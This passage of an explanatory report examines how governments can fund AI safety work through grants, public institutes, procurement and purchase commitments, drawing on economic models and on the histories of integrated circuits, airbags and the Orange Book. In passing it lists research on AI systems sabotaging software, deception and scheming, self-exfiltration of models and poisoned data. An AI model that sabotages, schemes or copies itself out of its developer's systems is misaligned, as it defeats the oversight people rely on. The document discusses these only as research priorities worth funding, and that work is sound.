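# Government procurement and public funding of AI safety research and infrastructure

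## Why markets may underinvest in AI safety, and how governments can pay for it

Governments spend public money to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems less likely to cause harm. They give grants to researchers, run public institutes that test AI models, write safety requirements into contracts to buy AI, and promise to buy products that do not exist yet. They used the same methods for microchips, car airbags, secure computers and vaccines long before AI. The economic case for this spending rests on the claim that companies will do too little safety work on their own. That claim is plausible for some kinds of safety work and wrong for others, and a government that cannot tell which is which will pay companies for work they would have done anyway.

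AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to detect when they do not. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a list that scientists from several countries drew up at a conference, divides the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring them and intervening after release. An example of such research would be a study of whether one AI program can catch another sabotaging software. Safety infrastructure means the shared resources that this research needs, such as test software, computing access and expert institutions. It would also include a public database where hospitals and banks record AI failures so that others can avoid them.

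### Public goods, and a tool that nobody builds

A public good is something that one user can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. A published method for testing AI models is an example. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not reflected in its price. For example, if a fraudster uses a chatbot to write his letters, his victim is harmed but had no part in the chatbot's sale. A spillover is a benefit that others gain from an organisation's research without paying for it, as when a rival reads about a new training method and copies it.

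How much of a public good should a society provide? The usual answer is the Samuelson condition, after the economist Paul Samuelson. A loaf of bread goes to one buyer, and it is worth baking if that buyer values it at more than it costs. Everyone can use the same unit of a public good at once, so the values add up, and provision should grow until

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where MB₁ is the benefit that the first person gets from one more unit (the marginal benefit), and so on through all n people, and MC is the cost of that unit. A company deciding for itself sets the whole cost against its own benefit alone.

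In a hypothetical case, a shared tool for checking AI models for dangerous behaviour would cost $10M to build. Three developers would each gain $4M from it, and the public would gain $30M in avoided harm. A developer that built the tool alone would lose $6M, so none would do so, although the total benefit of $42M is more than four times the cost.

The three developers could split the cost, since their joint gain of $12M narrowly exceeds $10M. But each has a reason to understate what the tool is worth to it, hoping for a smaller share of the bill, and if one drops out, the other two would gain only $8M from a tool that costs $10M. If a fourth developer also stood to gain $4M, any three could cover the cost, and each would prefer to let the other three pay. Economists call this free-riding, and states can do it to each other too. If the tool cost $13M, no group of three would fund it, even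 though $42M would still be at stake.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues for this kind of cooperation as a way for the leading developers to avoid a race to the bottom. Where it works, it costs the taxpayer less than a grant. But developers will tend to cooperate on what they stand to gain from, which in the example is $12M out of $42M.

The government can pay the $10M instead. Taxes distort what people earn and buy, so each public dollar costs society somewhat more than a dollar. Economists call this cost per dollar the marginal cost of public funds. If it were $1.30, the tool would cost society $13M, still far below $42M.

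If one of the three developers would instead gain $11M from the tool, because a large customer insists on such tests, it would build the tool on its own and come out $1M ahead. A $10M grant would pay it for something it had already decided to do. The tool and the public's $30M benefit would be the same with or without the grant, but society would lose $3M in collecting the money, at a cost of $1.30 for each dollar raised. The grant would have zero additionality, which is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the public money.

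The net effect of public spending can be worse than zero. A developer that expects the government to build the tool gains $11M by waiting and only $1M by building, so public spending displaces private effort. This is called crowding out. It can also happen when few researchers are able to do the work. A new grant programme may then fill its projects by drawing researchers away from other safety projects, barely increasing the total amount of research. Economists have measured how often crowding out happens with other kinds of research spending.

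Public funding may still help even with the $11M developer. The Samuelson condition concerns the next unit, and the developer will stop adding tests to its tool once they no longer pay for themselves, even if the public would gain from more. It may also keep the tool secret, in which case most of the $30M never reaches anyone. A grant could get the developer to add those tests or publish the tool.

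For the gravest risks, the sum of benefits could be very large. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people would each pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which implies a value of $10 million per life. In most of his scenarios, the benefits could justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even with no weight on future generations. How much is worth spending depends on how effectively the money reduces risk. A high willingness to pay also doesn't show which projects companies would have funded without public funding.

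### What companies fund and what they may neglect

Developers have commercial reasons to do some safety work. An airline, for example, does not want a support chatbot that insults passengers or invents a refund policy. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that uncertainty about AI risk is a major barrier to adoption by large firms, and that AI vendors have resorted to unlimited indemnities, promises to cover a customer's losses, to keep up their sales. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives an example of safety work with commercial value: reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Companies have refined this technique extensively. It makes the product more pleasant to use as well as safer, and a grant would probably have added little to that work.

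Companies have less incentive to invest in safety when the benefits go to people other than their paying customers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes this as a market failure. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the system's price does not reflect the harm to the person depicted. Competition adds to the problem, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Liability law might correct some of this, but Bengio and colleagues consider this uncertain because responsibility is spread over model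 developers, application builders, deployers and users.

In the theoretical literature on racing, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models developers who compete under a common risk of disaster. It divides the hurdle that determines whether they race into three parts: how heavily they discount the future, the hazard they impose on everyone else, and the contest for the prize. The paper treats underinvestment in safety under competition as a familiar mechanism, and its contribution is to quantify each part.

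Then there is the research itself. Refining a known technique is cheap to start and pays back soon. Exploratory work, such as the attempt to build AI systems with mathematically provable safety guarantees, has large costs up front, and rivals can use the results for nothing. Trout strongly suspects that the market undersupplies this exploratory work and regards public grants as essential to it. (Trout works for an AI insurance company and favours compulsory insurance as a further remedy, while conceding that insurers will not fund speculative techniques that have no bearing on their policyholders' products.)

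A different problem with tests of dangerous capabilities is that the developer may not want to know the results or share them. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, note that a developer can have an incentive to understate what its model can do to meet regulatory standards, but they add that companies have done some work on detecting hidden capabilities.

Companies have reason to fund mainly the features that customers pay for, and they may neglect shared methods, independent tests and the protection of third parties. The evidence for this neglect is weaker than the theory. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) conceded that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and argued from economic principles and from other industries. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have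 higher priority, but the survey recorded opinions and did not measure what companies spend or what they would spend if a government paid.

### Tsoy's model of the supply chain

A formal model can at least show where in the industry safety investment would fall short. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a purely theoretical one, without data, of a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies that use the language model as a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, and in the basic version of the formal model the provider bears none of the damage.

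Events run in four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms compete for customers.

Safety training lowers a firm's cost per unit of output along a curve:

cost = a + b / N^β, where N = k + n^ρ

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider uses and k is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data fits a firm's task less well than the firm's own data does. The term b sets how much poor safety training costs the firm, β sets how quickly more data reduces that cost, and a is the cost that would remain after perfect training.

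The firms invest in safety to reduce accidents, and the provider invests because a safer model can command a higher fee. But the two sides bargain over the fee, so the firms keep part of the gain. With subscription fees, the provider's share equals its bargaining power, which runs from 0 to 1. If that share and ρ are both one half, and the firms are still adding training of their own, Tsoy's formulas put the provider's level of safety data at a quarter of the level that would maximise the industry's joint profit. The firms would collectively be willing to pay the provider to do more, but their separate negotiations do not bring this about.

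Competition for customers, by contrast, gives firms a reason to invest more in safety. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes bookings from its rivals. Because part of its gain comes at their expense, each agency invests more than would maximise the industry's total profit. With three firms and moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical), a firm that cuts its own costs gains about 1.7 times as much as the industry as a whole. If the services are close enough substitutes, safety investment can even exceed the level that maximises what Tsoy calls market welfare, the sum of profits and consumers' benefit from their purchases. That measure does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the investment is "too much" only in a narrow sense. More competition does not always bring more safety, since it also cuts the profits that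 pay for safety training.

A subsidy paid to the wrong party can change what that party does without making the final product safer. While the firms are adding training of their own, they top up whatever the provider has done to the same total. A modest subsidy to the provider then saves the firms some duplicated work but leaves the product's safety unchanged, whereas a subsidy to the firms improves it. If the provider already does so much that the firms add nothing, the subsidy has to go to the provider to improve safety.

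Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk because the cost curve in the model comes from scaling laws, regularities by which an AI system's errors shrink smoothly as training data grows. Such a curve suits frequent, lower-impact failures such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, but nobody has one for a disaster that has not happened. Accidents also hurt the firms in Tsoy's model, through lost reputation or penalties. In a catastrophe, however, most of the victims may have had no part in the sale, and the damages may exceed everything the company owns. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and Trout lists this among the distortions that lead firms to take too little care. The travel agencies' generous spending on chatbot behavior is therefore little reason to expect firms to spend enough on preventing, say, an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

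### What researchers would put money into

If public money should go to research that companies underfund, someone has to identify that research. O'Brien and colleagues listed 105 technical areas in AI reliability and security, grouped into 20 categories, and invited 515 researchers to rate them, chiefly people who had published in those areas. Fifty-three of them, about one in ten, did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Roughly half of those who described their background worked in academia, and only one worked mainly for a government.

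Respondents chose the categories they knew and scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. For importance, they rated how strongly they agreed that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that a further $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores. Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow ranked first, ahead of tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and tests for deception and scheming.

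For governments, the more interesting list may be the one of areas that scored high on importance and markedly lower on what $10M could achieve:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability at $10M | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 6–7 |
| How language models reason, and the limits of it | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3–4 |
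| Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's systems | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows) | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
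| Iterated distillation and amplification (using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones) | 4.00 | 3.22 | 9 |

Most of these are security engineering. O'Brien and colleagues infer that the work needs larger, multi-year programmes, which governments are well placed to fund.

The ratings are weak evidence. With four raters, a one-point change by one person shifts the average by 0.25, enough to reorder the table. Many respondents had presumably published in the areas they were rating, which may have biased their scores. A low score for $10M is also not evidence that $100M would succeed.

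For a government, a larger gap in the two scores is that they do not measure whether companies would do the work anyway. In weight security, for example, a developer has a strong reason to guard its weights because they are among the most valuable things it owns. It has less reason to pay for protecting the people a thief might harm with a stolen model, so it will probably spend less than society would want. A grant could fund the additional security, or it could pay for security the developer was about to buy itself, as with the $11M developer and its test tool.

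### Four ways to pay, and who loses if the work fails

Governments have four main ways to pay for AI safety work, and they differ in who bears the loss when a project fails. Suppose the $10M test tool has only a 50% chance of working.

**Research grants** are push funding, meaning the government pays for effort before a result exists. If a tool funded by a $10M grant fails, taxpayers lose the money, while the researchers have been paid and lose some time and perhaps some standing. Grants suit exploratory work, where nobody can define success in advance. The drawback is that the agency must choose projects on their promise, and applicants usually know more than the agency does about their chances of success.

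**Public institutions**, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, employ their own researchers and test models themselves. Here too the taxpayer bears the cost of failure, and for longer, because the government pays for salaries and computers every year whether or not a given project works. In return, the government gets expertise from people who have no product to sell. The staff risk the next government cutting the budget or changing the institution's purpose.

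**Purchases with requirements** work through procurement, the buying of goods and services by public bodies. The government buys an AI system it needs anyway and makes safety a condition of the contract, such as passing an independent test. Tomei and colleagues count procurement among the market mechanisms that can govern AI, alongside insurance, auditing and investors' checks on the companies they fund. Under a fixed price, the seller bears the risk of failing to meet the requirement. If the contract reimburses the seller's costs, the government pays for overruns. In both cases, the public bears the risk that the requirement is poor, or that a system passes the test and then fails in use. The government also has to be an important customer, since a seller with a big enough private market can decline the contract.

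With a **purchase commitment**, a form of pull funding, the government promises to buy a product that does not exist yet and pays on delivery. One type, the advance market commitment, is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that meets a stated specification. If a developer spends $10M on a tool that fails, the developer bears that loss and taxpayers pay nothing.

Developers will want compensation for taking that risk. With an even chance of success and no other income from the tool, a developer needs a promised price of $20M to break even on average, and a cautious developer will want more. Tomei and colleagues account for this caution with a formula that values a risky investment at its expected return minus λ times the standard deviation of that return, where λ measures dislike of risk. With λ at 0.2 and a promised price of P, the developer's expected return is 0.5P − $10M and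 the standard deviation is 0.5P. The investment is therefore worth 0.4P − $10M, and the price has to reach $25M. The government would then pay $12.5M on average, compared with $10M for the grant. The extra $2.5M pays for moving the risk of failure onto the developer. This may be worth paying, because a developer that privately thinks the tool will not work has no reason to take the offer, but might have taken the grant.

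Both sides still bear some risk. The government may specify the wrong tool and have to buy it anyway. The developer may finish the work and find that a new government does not want to pay, so a careful company will ask, before it spends anything, whether a court would enforce the promise and whether the money is already set aside.

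## Early integrated circuits and airbags as government purchases

In 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit that American companies shipped. By 1968 it bought 37% of a market that had grown to 78 times its 1962 size. Tomei and colleagues use the Apollo space programme, one of the first large customers, as their case study of procurement, and the government does seem to have paid for early circuits before private buyers would. But governments buy only a small share of today's AI, so it matters whether the circuit purchases worked because the government was almost the whole market. A federal order for 5,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1980s was a far smaller share of the car market.

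### Why the Air Force and NASA wanted a new kind of circuit

An integrated circuit is a single piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, that holds transistors, other components and the connections between them. Before integrated circuits, manufacturers wired electronic systems together from separate parts, but the systems were becoming too complex for this method. The number of active electronic components in a bomber rose twelvefold between the B-17 of the Second World War and the B-58 of the 1950s, according to *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a mid-1960s account by Air Force Systems Command. Some complex airborne equipment ran for only minutes between failures.

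If a system has n parts, each part fails at a rate of λ per hour, and any one failure stops the system, then

average time between failures = 1 / (n × λ)

A system with 10,000 parts that each fail once in a million hours will stop about every 100 hours, and doubling the number of parts halves that time. Transistors broke less often than vacuum tubes, but the number of parts in a system grew faster than the reliability of each part. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a RAND Corporation paper on the government's role in microelectronics, points out that many failures also occurred at the connections between parts. An integrated circuit removes most of those connections.

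In 1958 the Air Force wanted devices that were at least ten times as reliable as existing components, much smaller, and cheaper than what they replaced. The armed forces had already begun funding several approaches of their own, none of them the integrated circuit. The Navy had spent about $5M on Tinkertoy, a scheme for assembling stacks of components by machine, but newer ways of making transistors had overtaken it by the time it ended in 1953. The Army spent $26M on miniature modules between 1957 and 1963. The Air Force favoured "molecular electronics", in which one block of material would perform a circuit's whole function without copying the circuit part by part.

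Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a working integrated circuit in 1958 without government funding, though he knew the armed forces were interested. The next year Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor realised that a process his company already used for transistors could mass-produce such circuits. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, compares the prospect of large military contracts to a prize that led Texas Instruments to risk its own money. In the previous section's terms, this was pull funding without a binding promise. The Air Force then paid Texas Instruments $1.15M to design and make silicon circuits for specific functions.

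Slomovic credits two decisions with moving integrated circuits into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype of Apollo's onboard guidance computer would use them. Shortly afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile. Both choices were risky because the technology was new, but every extra pound on a rocket takes more fuel to lift. The historian Leslie Berlin, in FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018), says the Defense Department was "willing to pay almost anything for a lightweight, reliable circuit". IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, was not willing to pay that much and left integrated circuits out of its new 360 series of computers.

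### How orders brought prices down

The economist John Tilton compiled the yearly figures that later historians use. The last column is the difference between the two columns of sales:

| Year | US shipments ($M) | Bought by government ($M) | Government share | Bought by others ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
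| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

Tilton's figures for the first three years are estimates, and other counts are lower. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965), a trade survey, put the military's share of 1964 sales at about 65%. A second series that Mowery reproduces puts the government's share at 55% in 1965. Even on the lower figures, the government bought more than half of the output until 1965.

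The two famous programmes, Apollo and Minuteman II, bought a smaller share of the government's integrated circuits than their reputation suggests. According to *1962*, a Computer History Museum page on early aerospace uses, the Apollo computer consumed 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, or $4M to $6M in total. Autonetics, the contractor for Minuteman II's guidance, bought $16M worth in 1965. Even if all of Apollo's purchases had fallen in that year, the two programmes together would have made up less than 40% of federal purchases.

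Large orders mattered because companies learned by producing. Early production runs contain many defective circuits, and engineers find the causes and remove them batch by batch. Tilton found that the cost of early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30% with each doubling of cumulative output, meaning everything made so far. After d doublings,

cost = starting cost × (1 − r)^d

where r is the fall per doubling. If prices follow costs, a circuit that starts at $20, the low end of what Apollo paid, gets down to $2 after about 6.5 doublings when r is 30% and just over 10 when it is 20%. Cumulative output then has to grow somewhere between 90 and 1,300 times. Someone has to buy the expensive early units on the way, and the builders of missiles and spacecraft had the strongest reason to do so. Once the price had come down far enough, computer makers bought circuits too, and their orders pushed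 it down further.

Prices fell because of competition as well as learning. By mid-1964 sellers were quoting about $3 for a simple circuit in orders approaching 100,000, for delivery late that year. Fairchild had cut its prices that spring, and a competitor told the trade magazine Electronics (1964) that "the war is on". Some of the fall therefore came out of profit margins.

Military contracts also helped create that competition. The armed forces did not want a missile to depend on one factory, so they required each supplier to arrange a second source, another American company that could make an identical part. Companies exchanged designs and enough knowledge of their processes for the copies to match. The rule thus gave rivals knowledge that a supplier would normally guard. Smaller firms often welcomed it, because customers were more willing to design a new firm's circuit into a product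 if an established company could also supply it.

### What the buyers demanded, and what reached other customers

Military circuits had to work across a wider range of temperature and radiation than commercial ones. Suppliers screened them and put them through burn-in (running parts under stress so that weak ones fail before delivery), which raised the price. The second-source rule also served as a check on suppliers, because an outside company had to reproduce the part exactly. The armed forces told suppliers a lot about how their circuits performed in use, and Slomovic lists this feedback among the reasons suppliers learned quickly.

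Apollo used one standard type of logic circuit throughout, while Minuteman II used about 20 custom designs, according to Chiappa's *Gov. & the machine(s) we love* (2015), a mailing-list post that draws on two histories of Apollo. Buying one part in bulk gives engineers more chances to see how it fails, and other customers can use the same part. Even so, RadioLocman's *No Electronics, No Moon Landing* reports that the MIT engineers who designed the Apollo computer struggled to keep up a supply of good circuits.

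The measured failure rates were low, although the best early figures come from Fairchild, which was selling the circuits. In its own life tests, five circuits failed in the first 6.7 million circuit-hours and three in the next 26.3 million, so the rate fell from about 0.75 failures per million circuit-hours to 0.11. By 1964, the circuits in the Apollo guidance computer had run for 19 million circuit-hours with two failures, one of which happened when someone moved the computer. At that rate, a computer with 5,000 circuits would run for about 11 weeks between failures. Fairchild also claimed that equipment with integrated circuits was ten times as reliable as the same equipment built from separate parts, which is the improvement the Air Force had asked for in 1958. These figures are based on a handful of failures and do not separate the effect of the buyers' testing from that of having fewer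 connections to break.

Some military devices went straight into civilian products, but more often, Slomovic writes, suppliers used what they had learned from military production to design new circuits for commercial customers. Some of the circuits sold commercially may also have been military rejects. When Fairchild cut its prices in 1964, spokesmen for Texas Instruments and Hughes told *Electronics* that Fairchild was dumping circuits that had failed to meet government specifications. If they were right, the government's high prices helped to pay for whole batches, including the rejects that commercial buyers got cheaply.

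The military's formal reliability procedures carried over less well to the commercial market. According to Slomovic, commercial companies later became reluctant to sell to the armed forces partly because of their stringent assurance programme and the duty to keep supplying the same chip for a weapon's whole life. By the 1970s, according to Mowery, circuits built to military specifications often performed worse than commercial ones, although they could stand more heat and vibration. By 1988, advocates of merging the military and commercial industries disputed even that advantage, arguing that the commercial chips mounted on car engines could already survive the conditions the military specified. Carmakers are demanding customers too, so missile programmes don't account for all of the reliability of later commercial chips.

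### Would the industry have grown anyway?

Government purchases did not cause the invention of the integrated circuit. A large 1977 MIT study, quoted by Slomovic, found that defence-funded projects had directly produced almost none of the major innovations in semiconductors. The argument for the purchases is that they helped the market grow afterwards. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* attributes the circuits' slow start to their high production cost, and credits government orders with lowering that cost and dispelling doubts about reliability. Mowery likewise concludes that military demand produced the early growth and the price cuts that created a large commercial market.

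Private demand soon followed, though. Scientific Data Systems, a start-up, shipped the first commercial computer with integrated circuits in 1964, when the government was still buying most of the output. Telephone exchanges and large computers would eventually have needed something similar. Slomovic considers the view that government intervention at best "might have produced the industry a few years earlier", but then doubts the question itself, because new circuits suggested new uses, which called for better circuits, in both the military and civilian markets.

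I don't think the question is quite so hopeless, to judge by Tilton's figures.

Companies had sold a total of $61M of circuits by the end of 1964, and cumulative sales to customers other than the government did not reach that figure until about the middle of 1966. Starting from the $140M sold by the end of 1965 gives a similar gap. So if the government had bought nothing and private customers had bought what they did, the industry would have gained its production experience about 15 to 18 months later. The real delay would probably have been longer, because government orders had already lowered the prices private customers paid. But it could have been somewhat shorter if military work tied up engineers who would otherwise have served private customers. A delay of a few years seems a fair guess, and a permanent loss seems unlikely.

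G.W.A. Dummer of Britain's Royal Radar Establishment described the idea of an integrated circuit in 1952, six years before Kilby built one. But Britain was scaling back its missile and space programmes just as the United States expanded its own, and European governments put more of their money into research and less into development. European defence ministries also favoured established suppliers, while the US armed forces bought from newcomers such as Texas Instruments. New firms made 63% of American semiconductor sales in 1959, although they received only 22% of federal research contracts.

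The United States and Europe differed in more than government purchasing. AT&T, whose Bell Laboratories had invented the transistor, licensed its patents widely and taught other companies how to make the device, partly because it faced an antitrust suit. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, stress this open licensing, the new firms it encouraged, and the size and make-up of demand from all customers.

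The Defense Department later tried to steer the technology again, although the government's share of integrated circuit purchases had fallen to 10% by 1978. In 1980 the department began the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme to get advanced chips for weapons. It planned to spend about $200M over six years and spent nearly $900M over ten. Slomovic reported in 1988 that the first phase had met its technical goals, but Mowery judges that the programme as a whole failed to meet its objectives because the government had little influence in a market dominated by commercial products. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices had stayed out, citing the risk that security rules would restrict what they could sell.

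### The airbag order

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys cars for federal agencies, never had much influence over carmakers. It bought about 50,000 vehicles a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), while the country as a whole bought more than ten million. In the early 1980s, the GSA decided to use some of its purchases to get cars with airbags on the road.

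Federal regulators had first proposed passive restraints, which protect people who do not buckle up, in 1969. These could be either airbags or belts that close across the rider automatically. In *Passive Restraints for Automobile Occupants* (1979), GAO, Congress's auditor, expected every new car to have one or the other from September 1983. The Reagan administration revoked the rule requiring them in 1981, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the revocation was unlawful.

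Carmakers objected to the cost of airbags and to the risks of selling them. GAO warned in a 1979 report that an inflating bag might injure someone sitting out of position. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) addressed other disputes in its *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984), including whether airbags suited small cars, the safety of sodium azide (the chemical that generated the gas), and carmakers' legal liability. Low volume raised the cost of airbags, as it had with circuits. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) put the extra cost of the federal cars at about $1,050 each, whereas airbag manufacturers claimed that a front-seat system would cost about $200 per car as standard equipment.

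General Motors opposed the GSA's specification, and only Ford bid. It supplied 5,000 Tempo sedans from the 1985 model year with driver-side airbags. NHTSA paid the extra cost, which GAO estimated at about $5.3M. At the delivery in February 1985, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole said she hoped the programme would encourage manufacturers to offer airbags to anyone who wanted one (Dole, 1985, *Remarks Prepared for Delivery by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole*). The GSA could not agree a price with Ford for 1986 cars and bought none. It ordered another 1,500 the following year, bringing the total to 6,500 (Los Angeles Times, *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*).

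GAO had warned that the order was too small to show statistically whether airbags saved lives, but expected it to show whether the industry could produce airbags, how reliable they were, and whether drivers would accept them. By March 1989, airbags had inflated in 167 crashes of cars in NHTSA-sponsored fleets, which also included 539 police cars with retrofitted bags. NHTSA reported no severe or critical injuries in those crashes. It knew of no bag that had failed to inflate when it should have, and of only two that had inflated without a crash. This record is encouraging, but even if the true failure rate were nearly 2%, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no failures in 167 crashes.

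Ford also learned of a wiring fault from the cars. Its *Owner Notification Program B61 Technical and Administrative Instructions* (1988) told dealers to repair corroded airbag wiring near the front sensors of GSA cars built in early 1985. A laboratory crash test would be unlikely to reveal corrosion that develops over years of exposure to weather.

Ford was selling driver-side airbags as an option on the Tempo and the similar Mercury Topaz by April 1986, according to Driver's *Saving Face* (1986), and insurance companies bought some for their own fleets. Chrysler made them standard on six car lines in 1988, according to Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988). The GSA's order can't be assumed to have led to Chrysler's decision, because a new federal rule came between them. In July 1984, months before the first Tempo arrived, Dole had ordered carmakers to phase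 in passive restraints, starting with 10% of 1987 models, as Nader recounts in *Air Bag Decision*. All new cars had to comply by the 1990 model year.

The rule better explains why every carmaker acted, since it applied even to companies that had never bid for a federal order. It does not fully explain why they chose airbags, because automatic belts also satisfied it. The order may have influenced that choice by giving Ford a reason to set up production and giving its competitors several years of evidence from ordinary driving. This effect is hard to isolate, since Mercedes-Benz was already offering airbags in the United States without a federal order. But Mercedes sold expensive cars and the Tempo was a cheap compact, so Ford's experience was more useful to a company deciding whether it could put airbags in ordinary cars.

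## The Orange Book and the market for secure computers

In the same years that Ford built airbag cars to fill a firm government order, the Defense Department was asking computer companies for a longer and riskier investment without placing an order. In August 1983 it published a list of security requirements, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. It offered to test products against these requirements and let companies expect that agencies would have to buy the products that passed. The government completed 76 evaluations under the Orange Book between 1984 and 1998, but only 15 were in the upper classes that its designers cared about most.

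### Secrets on a shared computer

In the 1960s computers began to serve many people at once, which put different users' data in the same memory. By 1970 the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which occasionally flew classified missions, wanted to plan them on mainframes it would share with staff who lacked security clearance. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts how an expert task force told the armed forces that no existing technology could do this safely. In 1972 a second panel estimated that the lack of secure shared computers cost the Air Force $100M a year, and proposed an $8M research programme. Test teams had succeeded whenever they tried to break into existing systems.

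The second panel proposed a reference monitor, a part of the system that checks every attempt to reach data, resists tampering, and is small enough for people to analyse completely. Its software form is called a security kernel. By the late 1970s ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, was funding at least four secure operating systems, but the government contractors building them had no way to get their work into the products that computer companies sold.

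Steve Walker, who had managed ARPA's security research before moving to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, wanted companies to build security into their normal products. The government would write the criteria and judge the results. In 1981 the Defense Department set up what became the National Computer Security Center to do this. Walker had proposed putting it in a civilian standards agency, but it went to the National Security Agency (NSA), whose director had threatened to go to the President to block Walker's proposal, according to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997).

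### The classes from D to A1

Each class of the Orange Book combined security features with assurance, meaning evidence that the features work as intended. The main additions at each step were:

| Class | Features | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| D, minimal protection | Little or nothing | None |
| C1, discretionary protection | Users decide who may open their files | Tests of the security features, with manuals and a description of the design |
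| C2, controlled access | Individual log-ins, a record of security events, and no access to another user's leftover data | A search for obvious flaws |
| B1, labelled protection | Secrecy labels, and access rules that users cannot override | An informal model of the security rules |
| B2, structured protection | Labels and rules for all of the system's resources | A formal model of the rules, and a search for hidden channels |
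| B3, security domains | Alarms for administrators and secure recovery after a crash | A kernel simple enough to analyse, and a convincing argument that its specification fits the model |
| A1, verified design | Essentially the same as B3 | Mathematical proof that the specification fits the model |

The large step in features came at B1. In a C2 system, the owner of a secret file can share it with anyone. From B1 upwards the system itself enforces rules drawn from the Bell–LaPadula model, which researchers at the MITRE Corporation developed for the Air Force in the early 1970s. If L stands for a secrecy level, then

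a program may read a file only if L(program) ≥ L(file)

a program may write to a file only if L(file) ≥ L(program)

A program runs at the level of the person using it. The first rule keeps someone with a Secret clearance out of Top Secret files. The second protects against hostile software: if a Top Secret analyst unknowingly runs a malicious program, the program can't copy what she sees into a Secret file. But the second rule also prevents her from sending an unclassified reply while she is working at the Top Secret level. Practical systems therefore needed "trusted" programs that could break this rule, and each exception weakened the mathematical case that the system was secure. Lipner reports that when the Naval Research Laboratory tried using a system based on the model to handle military messages, the system proved almost unusable.

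Information could also leak without any program writing a file. A Top Secret program can keep the processor busy until a chosen moment, and a Secret program can read the clock when its own turn comes. By repeating this, the first program can pass a message to the second. Designers found they could slow these channels but not remove them all without badly slowing the computer.

### What companies were to get in return

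The Center expected companies to get their existing products rated C2, add labels to reach B1, and then build the B2 to A1 systems that military users needed. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". Companies would pay for development and recover the cost through sales. The Defense Department made the criteria its official standard in December 1985, and a directive required their use throughout the department, according to FAS's *The Rainbow Books*, an online collection of the Center's manuals.

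As with the first integrated circuits, this was pull funding without a purchase commitment, because no agency had promised a quantity, a price or a date. Secure computers needed buyers as willing to pay as the missile builders had been, because assurance was expensive. In Honeywell's LOCK project, which ran from the late 1980s, the work required for an A1 rating added about 58% to the development cost of the security-critical software.

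### How an evaluation ran

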